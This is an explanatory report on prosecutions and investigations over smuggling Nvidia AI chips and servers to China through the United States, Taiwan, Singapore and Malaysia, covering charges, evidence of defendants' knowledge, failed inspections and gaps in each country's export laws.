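On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, 38, the owner of Earthmade Computer in the San Gabriel Valley, east of Los Angeles. A three-count indictment accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China by using false paperwork and shipping through third countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

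Dennis describes a route from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then to China, with $176 million in wire payments. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) adds Singapore to the route. Neither source gives the number of chips. At about $270,000 for an eight-chip server, $300 million would buy roughly 1,100 servers holding 9,000 chips, or fewer if they were Blackwells.

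The most important allegation is that Lui sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of the technology to the Chinese government. Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, said this in the department's announcement on the day of the arrest. So far it is an official's summary of an investigation. If prosecutors can prove it, it would show that one American reseller was able to supply the state on a large scale.

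### What left, what agents stopped and who has been convicted

Reports of these cases often add up figures that measure different things. Dennis, for example, counts about $974 million across four prosecutions by adding $510 million in servers that allegedly reached China in the Supermicro case, $300 million in Lui's case, the $160 million that Hsu exported or tried to export, and the $3.89 million that Janford received. The table lists the quantities separately. They are allegations, except for what Hsu and his company have admitted.

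| Case | Exported | Intercepted | Money received | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Not stated | At least $1 million | Two men charged, August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s | Ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s | $3.89 million | Charges announced, November 2025 |
| Hao Global and Gatekeeper | 60 H100 boards (up to 480 chips), plus relabelled goods of unknown quantity | 32 boards in Atlanta; $30.3 million of goods in New Jersey, including 728 H200s; 85 A100s | More than $50 million | Hsu and company pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
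| Earthmade Computer | Servers worth over $300 million | Not stated | $176 million | Lui arrested, October 2026 |

Even on generous assumptions, these cases cover a small share of the chips smuggled into China. All 7,000 chips that Hsu agreed to buy, 9,000 for Lui and a few thousand for the rest add up to fewer than 20,000, while Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled in 2024 and 2025 is about 450,000.

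Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison, and Hao Global faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain. Hsu was due for sentencing on 18 February 2026, but The Wire China's account, published after that date, mentions no sentence.

EconoTimes counts 14 defendants across these four cases and the Supermicro prosecution, and reports guilty pleas, judgments and one decision excluding key evidence. It does not say which case that decision came in or why the judge made it. It also does not mention any prison terms, forfeitures or acquittals. Agents seized property in the Houston case, but the government needs a further legal step, forfeiture, to take ownership of it.

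### How investigators found the goods

The New Jersey seizure began with a tip that agents received on 10 May 2025. That same day, they interviewed a representative of the logistics company storing the pallets. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that somebody had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart".

The government already had relevant records, because the New York shipping company had been filing export declarations for "adapters" since 12 March through an electronic system that US Customs and Border Protection administers. Fox says that in May agents searched that system for the company's past exports. They then connected the declarations to the false labels in the warehouse. A declaration for adapters going to Canada looks like ordinary trade unless there is already a reason to suspect the company.

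Investigators approached an employee of Yuan's firm, who agreed to inform without payment and led agents to the 85 A100s. On 28 May the employee told them that Nvidia chips were in the firm's office, and later supplied photographs, the labels that had been removed from the boxes and the shipping document. Agents followed the goods to a New Jersey warehouse, where the papers listed a German company as the buyer. After their visit, the papers were changed to show Taiwan as the destination. Agents found the shipment again before its flight.

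Some of the schemes ran for a long time before a seizure or arrests. Fox dates the Hong Kong logistics company's part in the conspiracy to November 2023, 18 months before the New Jersey seizure. In the ALX case, about 19 months passed between the $1 million payment and the arrests. Agents seized a shipment of Hsu's in Atlanta only about three months after his first chips left North Carolina, but he continued after that. By 14 March he was arranging to collect more chips from his supplier and have them taken to a warehouse in New York.

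These shipments were also easier to catch than most. The goods were on American soil, where federal agents can enter a warehouse, question a freight company and hold a shipment. They can't do the same when servers go from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China he found it striking that this scheme went directly through the United States, where law enforcement is much more active than in Malaysia or Singapore. Investigators therefore probably detect a larger share of the smuggling inside the United States than of smuggling worldwide.

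### Why knowledge is hard to prove

Mislabelled chips prove that someone broke the rules, but a conviction depends on what each defendant knew. The export control charge requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully, and the smuggling charge requires proof that the defendant acted fraudulently or knew that the goods were leaving the country illegally.

Many people can handle a shipment without knowing all of this. Lenovo, the seller, received a false account of who would use the goods. The logistics company in New Jersey received orders that typically gave the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents. One of Gong's workers told agents that he had relabelled goods four or five times and that Gong had never explained why. He had seen videos about chips that could not go to China and suspected that the work "was not a good thing". His suspicion is some evidence of guilty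 knowledge, but it does not show that he knew where the boxes were going.

The evidence against Gong is stronger on the relabelling than on the destination. In his messages, he sent workers to the warehouse and told them when to apply the labels. To connect him with Hong Kong, O'Neill points to another chat Gong belonged to, whose title contained the logistics company's name and the words "New York Equipment Label Changing Service". A jury could infer from the title that Gong knew who the customer was, but it would still have to decide whether he knew the boxes were leaving the country illegally.

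Yuan's knowledge is harder to establish. Fox alleges that he joined the conspiracy on 21 May 2025, eight days after agents had taken the New Jersey goods. Two days later a colleague of the buyers asked him to make sure that the inspectors did not mention China, and he answered "Alright". In June he discussed giving BIS a false account of who the customer was, and warned that manipulating the documents would be "quite obvious". These messages suggest that he knew there was something to hide from the authorities, but they don't show when he learned that the chips needed a licence. He may have thought at first that he was helping his parent company's business partner recover stolen property.

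Another message helps the defence. On 28 May, after agents had detained the goods, Yuan asked what the logistics company had to do with the goods and wrote that the reply to the government should be "based on the facts".

The 85 A100s may be the more damaging evidence, because Yuan knew by the time they left his office that the government had detained the other goods. According to Fox, Yuan let the informant remove Nvidia's labels but did not want false ones added. Fox quotes no instruction about the labels from Yuan himself, relying instead on a colleague's message about Yuan's wishes and the informant's interpretation of it.

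At a detention hearing in Virginia in December 2025, Yuan's lawyer asked a BIS agent whether there was evidence that Yuan had bought chips, applied false labels, filed false export papers or shipped anything himself. The agent replied each time that he did not know. He also said Yuan had received no payment. Humphreys reported that Magistrate Judge Lindsey Vaala told prosecutors their evidence was not "particularly strong" but found "just enough" of it to let the charge proceed. She agreed to release Yuan on bail, and prosecutors appealed.

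That hearing was a poor test of the whole case, because a different agent had sworn the complaint and a person can join a conspiracy without touching the goods. But the judge applied the probable cause standard, which is much lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a jury will need to convict.

A change in US policy has complicated the trial further. President Trump announced his approval of H200 sales on the same day that prosecutors announced the Houston charges, which cover H200s among other chips. Defence lawyers argued that records of his deliberations with Nvidia and China might help prove one defendant's innocence, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Judge Kenneth Hoyt indicated that he would dismiss the case if prosecutors failed to produce unpublished White House material, and in early June 2026 he ordered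 them to hand it over.

Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported that Hoyt withdrew the demand on 15 June, the day the trial was due to start, and delayed the trial. Prosecutors answer the policy argument by saying that nobody had a licence for these chips in 2025, whatever the President decided later. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export control cases at the Justice Department, suggested that they call a Commerce Department licensing officer to explain this to the jury.

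## What do the Supermicro case and the Taiwan indictment show about large server deals?

According to court papers, an outsider lied to Lenovo, which sold chips to Hao Global. In two other cases, prosecutors say people inside the selling companies helped. A New York indictment accuses a co-founder of Supermicro of sending servers to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia. An indictment in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, accuses an Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees of helping a false buyer pass the companies' checks. Neither Nvidia nor Supermicro is a defendant in either case. If the allegations are true, the inspections failed in both cases because people who wanted the sales to go through controlled what the inspectors saw.

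### What Company-1 bought, and what reached China

On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro in 1993 and was a senior vice president and board member. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes the alleged route in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers from Supermicro. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States and went first to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm repacked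 them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, though nobody had a licence to send them there. To get Supermicro to approve the orders, the defendants and Company-1's executives gave it false records showing Company-1 as the user.

AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, dates the scheme's start to around October 2023, the month BIS widened its licence requirement.

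Company-1, the alleged pass-through company, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China in about three weeks, between late April and mid-May 2025. The total that reached China through Company-1 should lie somewhere between those two figures, but the prosecutors' announcement doesn't give it.

News reports often treat the larger figure as the amount smuggled. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters on the day of the announcement that the three had been charged with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of technology to China. Fortune (2026) wrote of "conspiring to smuggle" that amount, which is closer to the charge. A conspiracy is an agreement, so it can cover all $2.5 billion even if some of the servers never left Southeast Asia. The subtitle of the prosecutors' announcement adds to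 the confusion by referring to the diversion of "billions of dollars' worth" of servers.

The $510 million covers only a few weeks and only servers that Supermicro assembled in the United States, so it is not the total for the whole scheme. The restriction to American-assembled servers may reflect the law as much as the facts, since the American smuggling statute covers only goods that leave the country.

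The spring shipments were also much larger than average. Company-1's $2.5 billion in purchases, spread evenly over two years, would be about $24 million a week, while the three weeks in 2025 averaged about $170 million, seven times as much. The H20 ban that April may have made Chinese buyers more eager, or the group may have been clearing stock that had built up.

At Epoch AI's conversion rate, $510 million worth of servers comes to about 29,000 H100e, against 141,000 for the full $2.5 billion.

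### Two inspections of the same dummy servers

In August 2025 Supermicro audited the servers that Company-1 was supposedly storing. Prosecutors say the real ones had already gone to China. The defendants had allegedly replaced them with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas that looked the same.

Some of the same dummies reappeared in a warehouse in December 2025, when the Commerce Department inspected it. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing for the visit. Prosecutors say the two unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked everything in Supermicro boxes. AsiaOne reports that the indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

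Prosecutors describe the December display as an attempt to pass the inspection but do not say how the officer judged it. Supermicro's chief executive wrote in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) that the schemes appeared to have deceived both federal authorities and the company's compliance team.

An inspector who only counts boxes and reads stickers can't tell a replica from a real server, because the case and sticker can be copied without the chips inside. To catch a replica, the inspector needs a test that only a working machine can pass, such as switching it on and reading the serial numbers stored in its chips.

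The inspector would need to test only a small number of machines. If half the servers in a warehouse were dummies, a random sample of ten would miss them all only about once in a thousand tries. If one in ten were a dummy, a sample of ten would miss them all 35% of the time, and a sample of thirty about 4% of the time. In a warehouse where every server is a replica, as prosecutors describe, one test is enough.

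Such a test requires electricity and someone who can operate the machine, and a real server that passes can still be shipped to China the next day. But even without a test, the warehouse was a reason for suspicion. Company-1 had declared that it would use the servers, and an AI server earns nothing in a box while it loses value as newer models come out.

### Sun's plea and Liaw's trial

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts. Three match the March charges: conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States and defraud the country. The fourth concerns obstruction of justice and was not in the March announcement. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun pleaded guilty as part of a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027.

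It is not clear whether Sun has agreed to testify. Courts often delay sentencing a cooperating defendant until after the testimony, so the late sentencing date would fit such an agreement, but it could have other explanations. Because of the plea, the existence of a conspiracy is no longer only an allegation, but the plea does not establish how many servers reached China or prove anything against Liaw.

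Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). He is free on a $5 million bond, and his trial was due to start on 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty*. It has since been moved to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). The delay came after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and receiving one does not make the company a suspect.

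Chang has not appeared in court, and prosecutors described him in March as a fugitive. The export control conspiracy charge carries up to 20 years in prison, and the other two March charges carry up to five years each.

### The Keelung indictment

Prosecutors in Keelung brought charges on 24 August 2026 over an order for 130 Supermicro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They say 74 of the servers reached customers in China. Reports differ on whether there are eight defendants or nine. Taipei Times (2026) explains that eight face charges over the exports, and the ninth is charged in a related case about money siphoned from a distributor.

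The investigation had moved quickly. Taiwan made its first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers in May. On 29 June, investigators searched Supermicro's Taiwan headquarters and two other companies, according to *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人* (王, 2026). Investigators questioned the Nvidia manager on 24 July and searched his office and home. By 28 July, seven people were in detention, according to *內鬼抓到了！涉嫌走私輝達高階 AI 晶片至中國，輝達經理羈押禁見* (TechNews, 2026).

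On paper, the two companies' checks were strict. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) sets out the rules as prosecutors describe them. A buyer had to be on Nvidia's whitelist and document who would use the servers and for what, and could not resell them. An order for more than eight servers also required staff from both companies to inspect the site. (Some reports put the threshold at eight.)

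The buyer was Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese company that sells servers. Prosecutors say two men who ran it had got it onto the whitelist, by undisclosed means, and planned from February 2025 to resell the machines for profit. The order went through Albatron Technology, a Supermicro distributor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. Flying Tiger declared that the servers would run in Taiwan, in space rented from the data centre company Chief Telecom.

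Chief Telecom lacked the electricity and the bandwidth for 130 such servers. An eight-chip Blackwell server draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so 130 would have needed about 1.8 megawatts before cooling. According to The Next Web (2026), the Nvidia manager and one of the Supermicro employees allegedly took "unsuspecting" colleagues to inspect the data centre and hid that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space. The manager then allegedly reported the inspection as complete, and Supermicro approved the sale.

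This inspection failed differently from the ones in the New York case. It took place before delivery, so there were no servers to count. The colleagues needed to check the lease and the site's power supply, which would have shown whether the machines could run there. But in both cases, asking where the servers would be plugged in would have exposed the problem.

Flying Tiger took delivery in three deals. Focus Taiwan and ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), an Associated Press report, between them account for every server:

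| Deal | Servers | What prosecutors say happened |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 2 + 64 | 50 went to China through Indonesia and 16 went directly |
| Third | 64 | 8 went through Japan and Hong Kong to China; the other 56 never left Taiwan |

The first deal stopped at two servers because the original buyer could not pay. Albatron's chief executive then allegedly introduced a Chinese buyer, although a distributor like Albatron would normally help check the customer. For the third deal, some defendants set up a company in Japan to receive the goods. Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities in the paperwork or shipment and stopped the 56 servers, more than two-fifths of the order.

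With eight chips each, the 74 servers would hold 592 chips, or about 1,500 H100e if a B300 counts the same as a B200. That is about a twentieth of the computing power in $510 million worth of Supermicro servers. The profits were still large. Prosecutors say the head of Flying Tiger, who is at large and has not been indicted, received more than $21.2 million from the resale, or about $286,000 a server. According to The Next Web, a B300 server costs around $1 million in China, close to double the American price, so he would have kept more than half of the markup.

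### What Taiwanese prosecutors could charge

Prosecutors charged the eight with breach of trust and forgery, not with illegal export. Sending an AI chip to China without permission was not a crime in Taiwan, as Bloomberg's *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026) explained in June. Taiwan restricted sales to blacklisted companies, including Huawei, but not to Chinese buyers in general. Officials could warn a seller that a shipment might break American rules, but they could prosecute only violations of other Taiwanese laws.

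The forgery charge rests on false statements about where the servers would run. Breach of trust covers people who manage someone else's affairs and betray that duty. Here the duty was to Nvidia and Supermicro, which makes them the injured parties. The same servers could have left Taiwan without a crime if the seller had known their destination and nobody had lied on a document.

The government has since promised to close this gap. *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) reported that Taiwan would add AI servers and the latest chips to its list of controlled exports. Smuggling them would then be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act, punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both. The change follows from a trade agreement with the United States that also lowered American tariffs on Taiwanese goods.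 It was still a plan in early November, when *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reported that the economics ministry intended to align its rules with the US foreign direct product rule. Even once in force, the change should not affect the Keelung defendants, because a new criminal law does not normally apply to earlier conduct.

The new offence would make cases easier to prove, since prosecutors would need to show that an export was unlicensed, not that someone betrayed an employer or forged a document. It would do less to raise the penalties. Prosecutors are already seeking the maximum of five years for four of the Keelung defendants. The new law's maximum is also five years, and the fine is less than a third of what the head of Flying Tiger allegedly made on each server. Taiwan punishes some other technology crimes much more severely. In April 2026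 a court there sentenced an engineer to ten years for stealing data from TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips.

Politics may explain some of the delay. Bloomberg said any curb on AI chip sales would probably provoke a response from Beijing, and reported that Taiwan's leaders were uneasy about restricting an industry that has made the island's stock market the world's fifth largest.

### How the companies describe their controls

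Supermicro presents itself as a victim of its own staff. In March, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) stressed that the company was not a defendant, and Liang called it a victim of "elaborate schemes" in his letter. The company has since dismissed Sun and cut ties with Liaw and Chang. After the Keelung indictment, it said the arrests of two former employees there had resulted from its cooperation with the authorities, and called its compliance programme "robust".

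Prosecutors in both places largely support that account. In New York, they say the defendants deceived Supermicro's compliance team. In Keelung, they say the defendants were "fully aware" of both companies' "rigorous internal control procedures". But these descriptions also help the prosecutors' cases. A breach of trust is clearer if the company's rules were strict, so prosecutors bringing that charge have a reason to describe the controls as rigorous. Neither indictment is an independent assessment of how well the controls worked.

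The allegations suggest that the controls depended heavily on the honesty of salespeople. Liaw was head of business development, and the two Supermicro employees in Keelung were sales managers. In August, Supermicro said that its current senior leaders had not known about the New York scheme. That statement doesn't cover Liaw, who was a senior vice president and a director while the scheme was allegedly under way. Fortune also notes that the company had violated export control rules before.

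Nvidia has said only that it will work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier publicly criticised Supermicro's compliance programme and called on the company to improve it, according to *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人* (何, 2026). The Keelung charges make it harder to treat the problem as Supermicro's alone. Prosecutors call the Nvidia manager the "key figure" responsible for authorising the release of the B300s, and they want the maximum sentence for him and three others.

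## What happened in Singapore and Malaysia?

Most of the routes prosecutors have described pass through Singapore or Malaysia. Many multinational companies run their Asian purchasing and invoicing from Singapore, and its port and airport handle goods for the whole region. Malaysia, just across the border, has had a boom in data centres. Until November 2026, most buyers in either country could also get Nvidia's best chips without a US licence. A new BIS rule now requires one in both countries and three others.

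Approved investment in Malaysian data centres rose from 1.25 billion ringgit in all of 2021 to 95.8 billion (about $23 billion) in the first half of 2026, Teoh reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). The country has about 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, and people in the industry estimate that half of it serves the Chinese market. Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their users.

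Big orders don't stand out in a boom like this. The 130 servers in the Keelung case were too many for the data centre that was supposed to house them, but even a thousand servers would draw only about 14 megawatts, or 1% of Malaysia's data-centre capacity. A list of Chinese customers is also weak evidence of smuggling, since they may have been renting computing power legally.

### Why Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue misleads

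In one quarter, 22% of Nvidia's billings went to Singapore, more than to any country except the United States, according to *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026). The figure drew suspicion because Singapore is far too small to use that many chips. But it shows only where the invoices went, and a company can pay from its Singapore office for chips shipped from Taiwan to a data centre in another country.

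Tan See Leng, then a trade minister, told Singapore's Parliament in February 2025 that less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue came from products sold to Singapore and physically delivered there. The rest of Nvidia's billing to Singapore involved no shipments into the country.

The lower figure is also incomplete because it covers only Nvidia's own sales. When Dell or Supermicro ships a server to a Singapore company, Nvidia has probably already recorded the chips inside as a sale to the server maker. All the servers in Singapore's criminal case came from such makers. So neither percentage measures how many Nvidia chips pass through Singapore.

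### The Aperia case

Singapore police carried out raids on 26 February 2025 after an anonymous tip-off, and three men were charged in court with fraud the next day. Two of them, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were the chief executive and chief operating officer of Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore technology company, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*. The third, Li Ming, is a Chinese national who allegedly controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. Two weeks later, prosecutors told the court that the case involved transactions worth $390 million, as Reuters reported in *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025).

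In April 2026 prosecutors charged a fourth person, Jenny Lim, the finance chief of a related company, Aperia International. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) reports that 22 people and companies were under investigation. Prosecutors brought further charges in July, including the first against companies, and charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, in mid-November. The table draws on the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) and, for Shi, on AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

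| Defendants | What prosecutors allege | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Wei, Woon, Lim and three Aperia companies | Between November 2023 and February 2025 they told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers it was buying | Eight counts of fraud for each person and eight among the companies; money laundering for the three people |
| Li and Luxuriate Your Life | In November 2023 Li twice told Supermicro that the company would keep the servers and lease them out, and that he was its employee | Two counts of fraud each; Li also faces three other charges, including fraudulent trading |
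| Shi | Two companies where he held senior posts acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, and he had reason to believe they were the proceeds of its fraud | 41 counts of acquiring the benefits of crime |

The charges against Shi help explain the earlier ones. If two other Singapore companies took 917 servers from Aperia International, then Aperia was not their end user, wherever they went later. At eight chips each, the servers would hold about 7,300 chips. At $270,000 a server, the price used for the American cases, they would have cost about $250 million, nearly two-thirds of the sum prosecutors gave in 2025.

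Prosecutors also say Wei put S$38 million (about US$29 million) of criminal proceeds towards a house valued at S$55 million. Police have blocked its sale. Adding the smaller sums in the money laundering charges against Wei, Woon and Lim brings the alleged proceeds to about US$33 million, if none of the money is counted twice, or a little under 9% of the $390 million in transactions. The companies may have kept more, but 9% looks like a middleman's margin. It is far below the markup on B300 servers, which later sold in China for nearly double the price, so other sellers further along the route may have made most of the profit.

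The servers' final destination is still unknown. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said in March 2025 that they had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and that there was some basis for assuming they had then gone elsewhere. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), he declined to speculate about China or about DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose chips American officials were investigating at the time. No public evidence shows that DeepSeek received these servers, though news reports often connect it with the case. Shanmugam said Singapore had acted on its own.

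Wei and the three Aperia companies are contesting all the charges, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026). The court scheduled pre-trial conferences for 14 August 2026. The addition of a new defendant in November suggests that a trial will not start soon.

### Why the charge is fraud

Breaking an American export control is not in itself a crime in Singapore. Shanmugam told Parliament in April 2026 that Singapore enforces only its own laws but expects companies to take other countries' controls into account. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026) gives his answer in full.

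Lying to a supplier is a crime in Singapore, however. Section 424B of the Penal Code punishes fraud by false representation with up to 20 years in prison per charge. That matches the maximum under the American export control statute and is four times the sentence Taiwanese prosecutors are seeking in Keelung.

Under this charge, prosecutors have to show that the defendants dishonestly misled Dell, Supermicro or Asus about who would use the servers. They also avoid having to prove the hardest part, that the servers reached China or that anyone needed a US licence to send them there. US rules matter mainly because they are why the suppliers asked who the end user was.

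Wei's lawyers have asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account and have said that the deals had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions. Confusion about changing US rules could explain why a company failed to get a licence. It explains less well why someone would tell a supplier that the buyer would keep the servers when the buyer intended to sell them, if that is what happened.

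As in Taiwan, fraud charges do not cover a sale in which the supplier knows where its servers are going. To prove fraud, prosecutors also need the supplier's records and witnesses, which may be abroad. Shanmugam said at the outset that Singapore would need information from both the United States and Malaysia.

Singapore has had trouble getting that information. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says Supermicro gave police only limited cooperation in the related Megaspeed investigation. Singapore raised the problem with American officials in July 2025 and repeated its request several times from September, but says it has received little help. This is hard to reconcile with Supermicro's statement that its cooperation led to the arrests in Taiwan, although the company may have cooperated more with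 one government than with another.

American officials have also been slow to share information with Singapore. Three weeks after New York prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges in March 2026, Shanmugam said the Americans had still not approached Singapore about any Singaporean involvement.

### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia's trade ministry announced an inquiry on the day of Shanmugam's press conference, according to The Star's *Miti investigating allegation Nvidia's AI chips moved to Malaysia from Singapore* (2025). In April 2025 the police opened an investigation under the Strategic Trade Act, Malaysia's export control law, into whether smugglers were using Malaysia as a transit point and whether local front companies were involved. Customs, the tax authority and the central bank joined the investigation.

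On 14 July 2025 the ministry began requiring a permit for all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips. The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) reported that the ministry relied on section 12 of the Act, a "catch-all" provision for goods not on the official control list. Importing the chips still needs no permit.

The legal text is narrower than the announcement. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), an analysis by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, explains that an exporter must give 30 days' notice if it knows or has reason to suspect that the chips may be used for a "restricted activity". The ministry then decides whether the shipment needs a permit. The Act defines a restricted activity as work on weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or dealing with people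 who do such work. On a plain reading, a company sending servers to an ordinary Chinese internet firm would not have to notify anyone.

If the ministry's broad description is right, exporting without a permit is an offence whatever the destination. On the law firm's reading, prosecutors would first have to connect the buyer with weapons work and show that the exporter had reason to suspect it. That is possible for a supplier to the Chinese military but much harder for most grey-market sales. In either case, a deliberate offence carries up to 10 years in prison, and a company can be fined up to 20 million ringgit (about $4.8 million). False customs declarations are a separate offence and may be easier to prove.

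It is unclear whether Malaysia has prosecuted anyone. In November 2026, nineteen months after the police investigation began, the home minister called it "very complex" and said the police had been updating the trade ministry. The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026), which reports these remarks, mentions no charges.

The trade minister, Johari Ghani, gave a different impression on 10 November. He said that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian affiliate of the Singapore company Megaspeed, was not under investigation, because there was no "credible evidence" and no foreign government had made a formal request. Three days later the ministry said it had never cleared either company. It was checking with customs whether they had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Officials had visited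 data centres where Speedmatrix rented space, but the ministry called this routine monitoring.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim also said no formal request had come from Singapore or the United States. But Shanmugam said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked Malaysia for information. Singapore's home affairs ministry says it later sought help from "destination jurisdictions" in the Megaspeed case. Perhaps the earlier request concerned only the Aperia servers, or Malaysia did not count it as formal.

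Malaysia has strong economic reasons for caution. Teoh reported that banks had halted about half of the financing deals for new data centres while waiting for American rules. Investors associated YTL Power's data centres with Megaspeed, and the company lost an eighth of its market value within days. By 18 November Johari was asking Washington to clarify its new licence requirement so that the ministry could notify 117 approved projects, according to Bernama's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

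### How Megaspeed bought its chips

Megaspeed is a cloud company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, including Alibaba. Singapore's government describes Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, as the company's former chief executive, chair and one of its key controllers.

McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, draws on *New York Times* reporting to describe how Megaspeed became a large buyer. In November 2023, only three weeks after BIS extended its licence requirement to companies with Chinese headquarters, a holding company owned by Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a newly created Singapore company. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

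At that point Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. McGuire says it then secured Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars in financing and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Suppliers shipped them without licences because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

The timing suggests a link to the new rule. The alleged false statements in the Aperia case also begin in November 2023, and prosecutors date the Supermicro scheme to around October. The rule made the buyer's identity and ownership matter much more in Southeast Asia, which gave buyers a reason to lie about them. But H100s were also becoming easier to get in late 2023, so sales would probably have risen anyway, and companies change their ownership for legitimate reasons.

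Megaspeed has bought more than 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, for between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. That is about $34,000 a chip, close to the price per chip in an eight-chip Hopper server.

### Two investigations and a no-sell list

American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore's police and customs began their own investigation in February 2025, looking for false declarations in server purchases. Singapore says it learned of the American interest only about four months later, on 24 June 2025, when BIS officers came to check Megaspeed's servers.

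Alice Huang attended the BIS check. Singapore police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence to charge her over the declarations. They also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed, so they gave her a warning and barred her from returning. She got her passport back on 26 February and left that day.

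Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people, none of whom has been in the country since the investigation began. In the United States, the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce Department's earlier handling of the case is also under inquiry. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. Singapore's prime minister said the next day that his country's investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

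Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed well before then. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). In June Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list.

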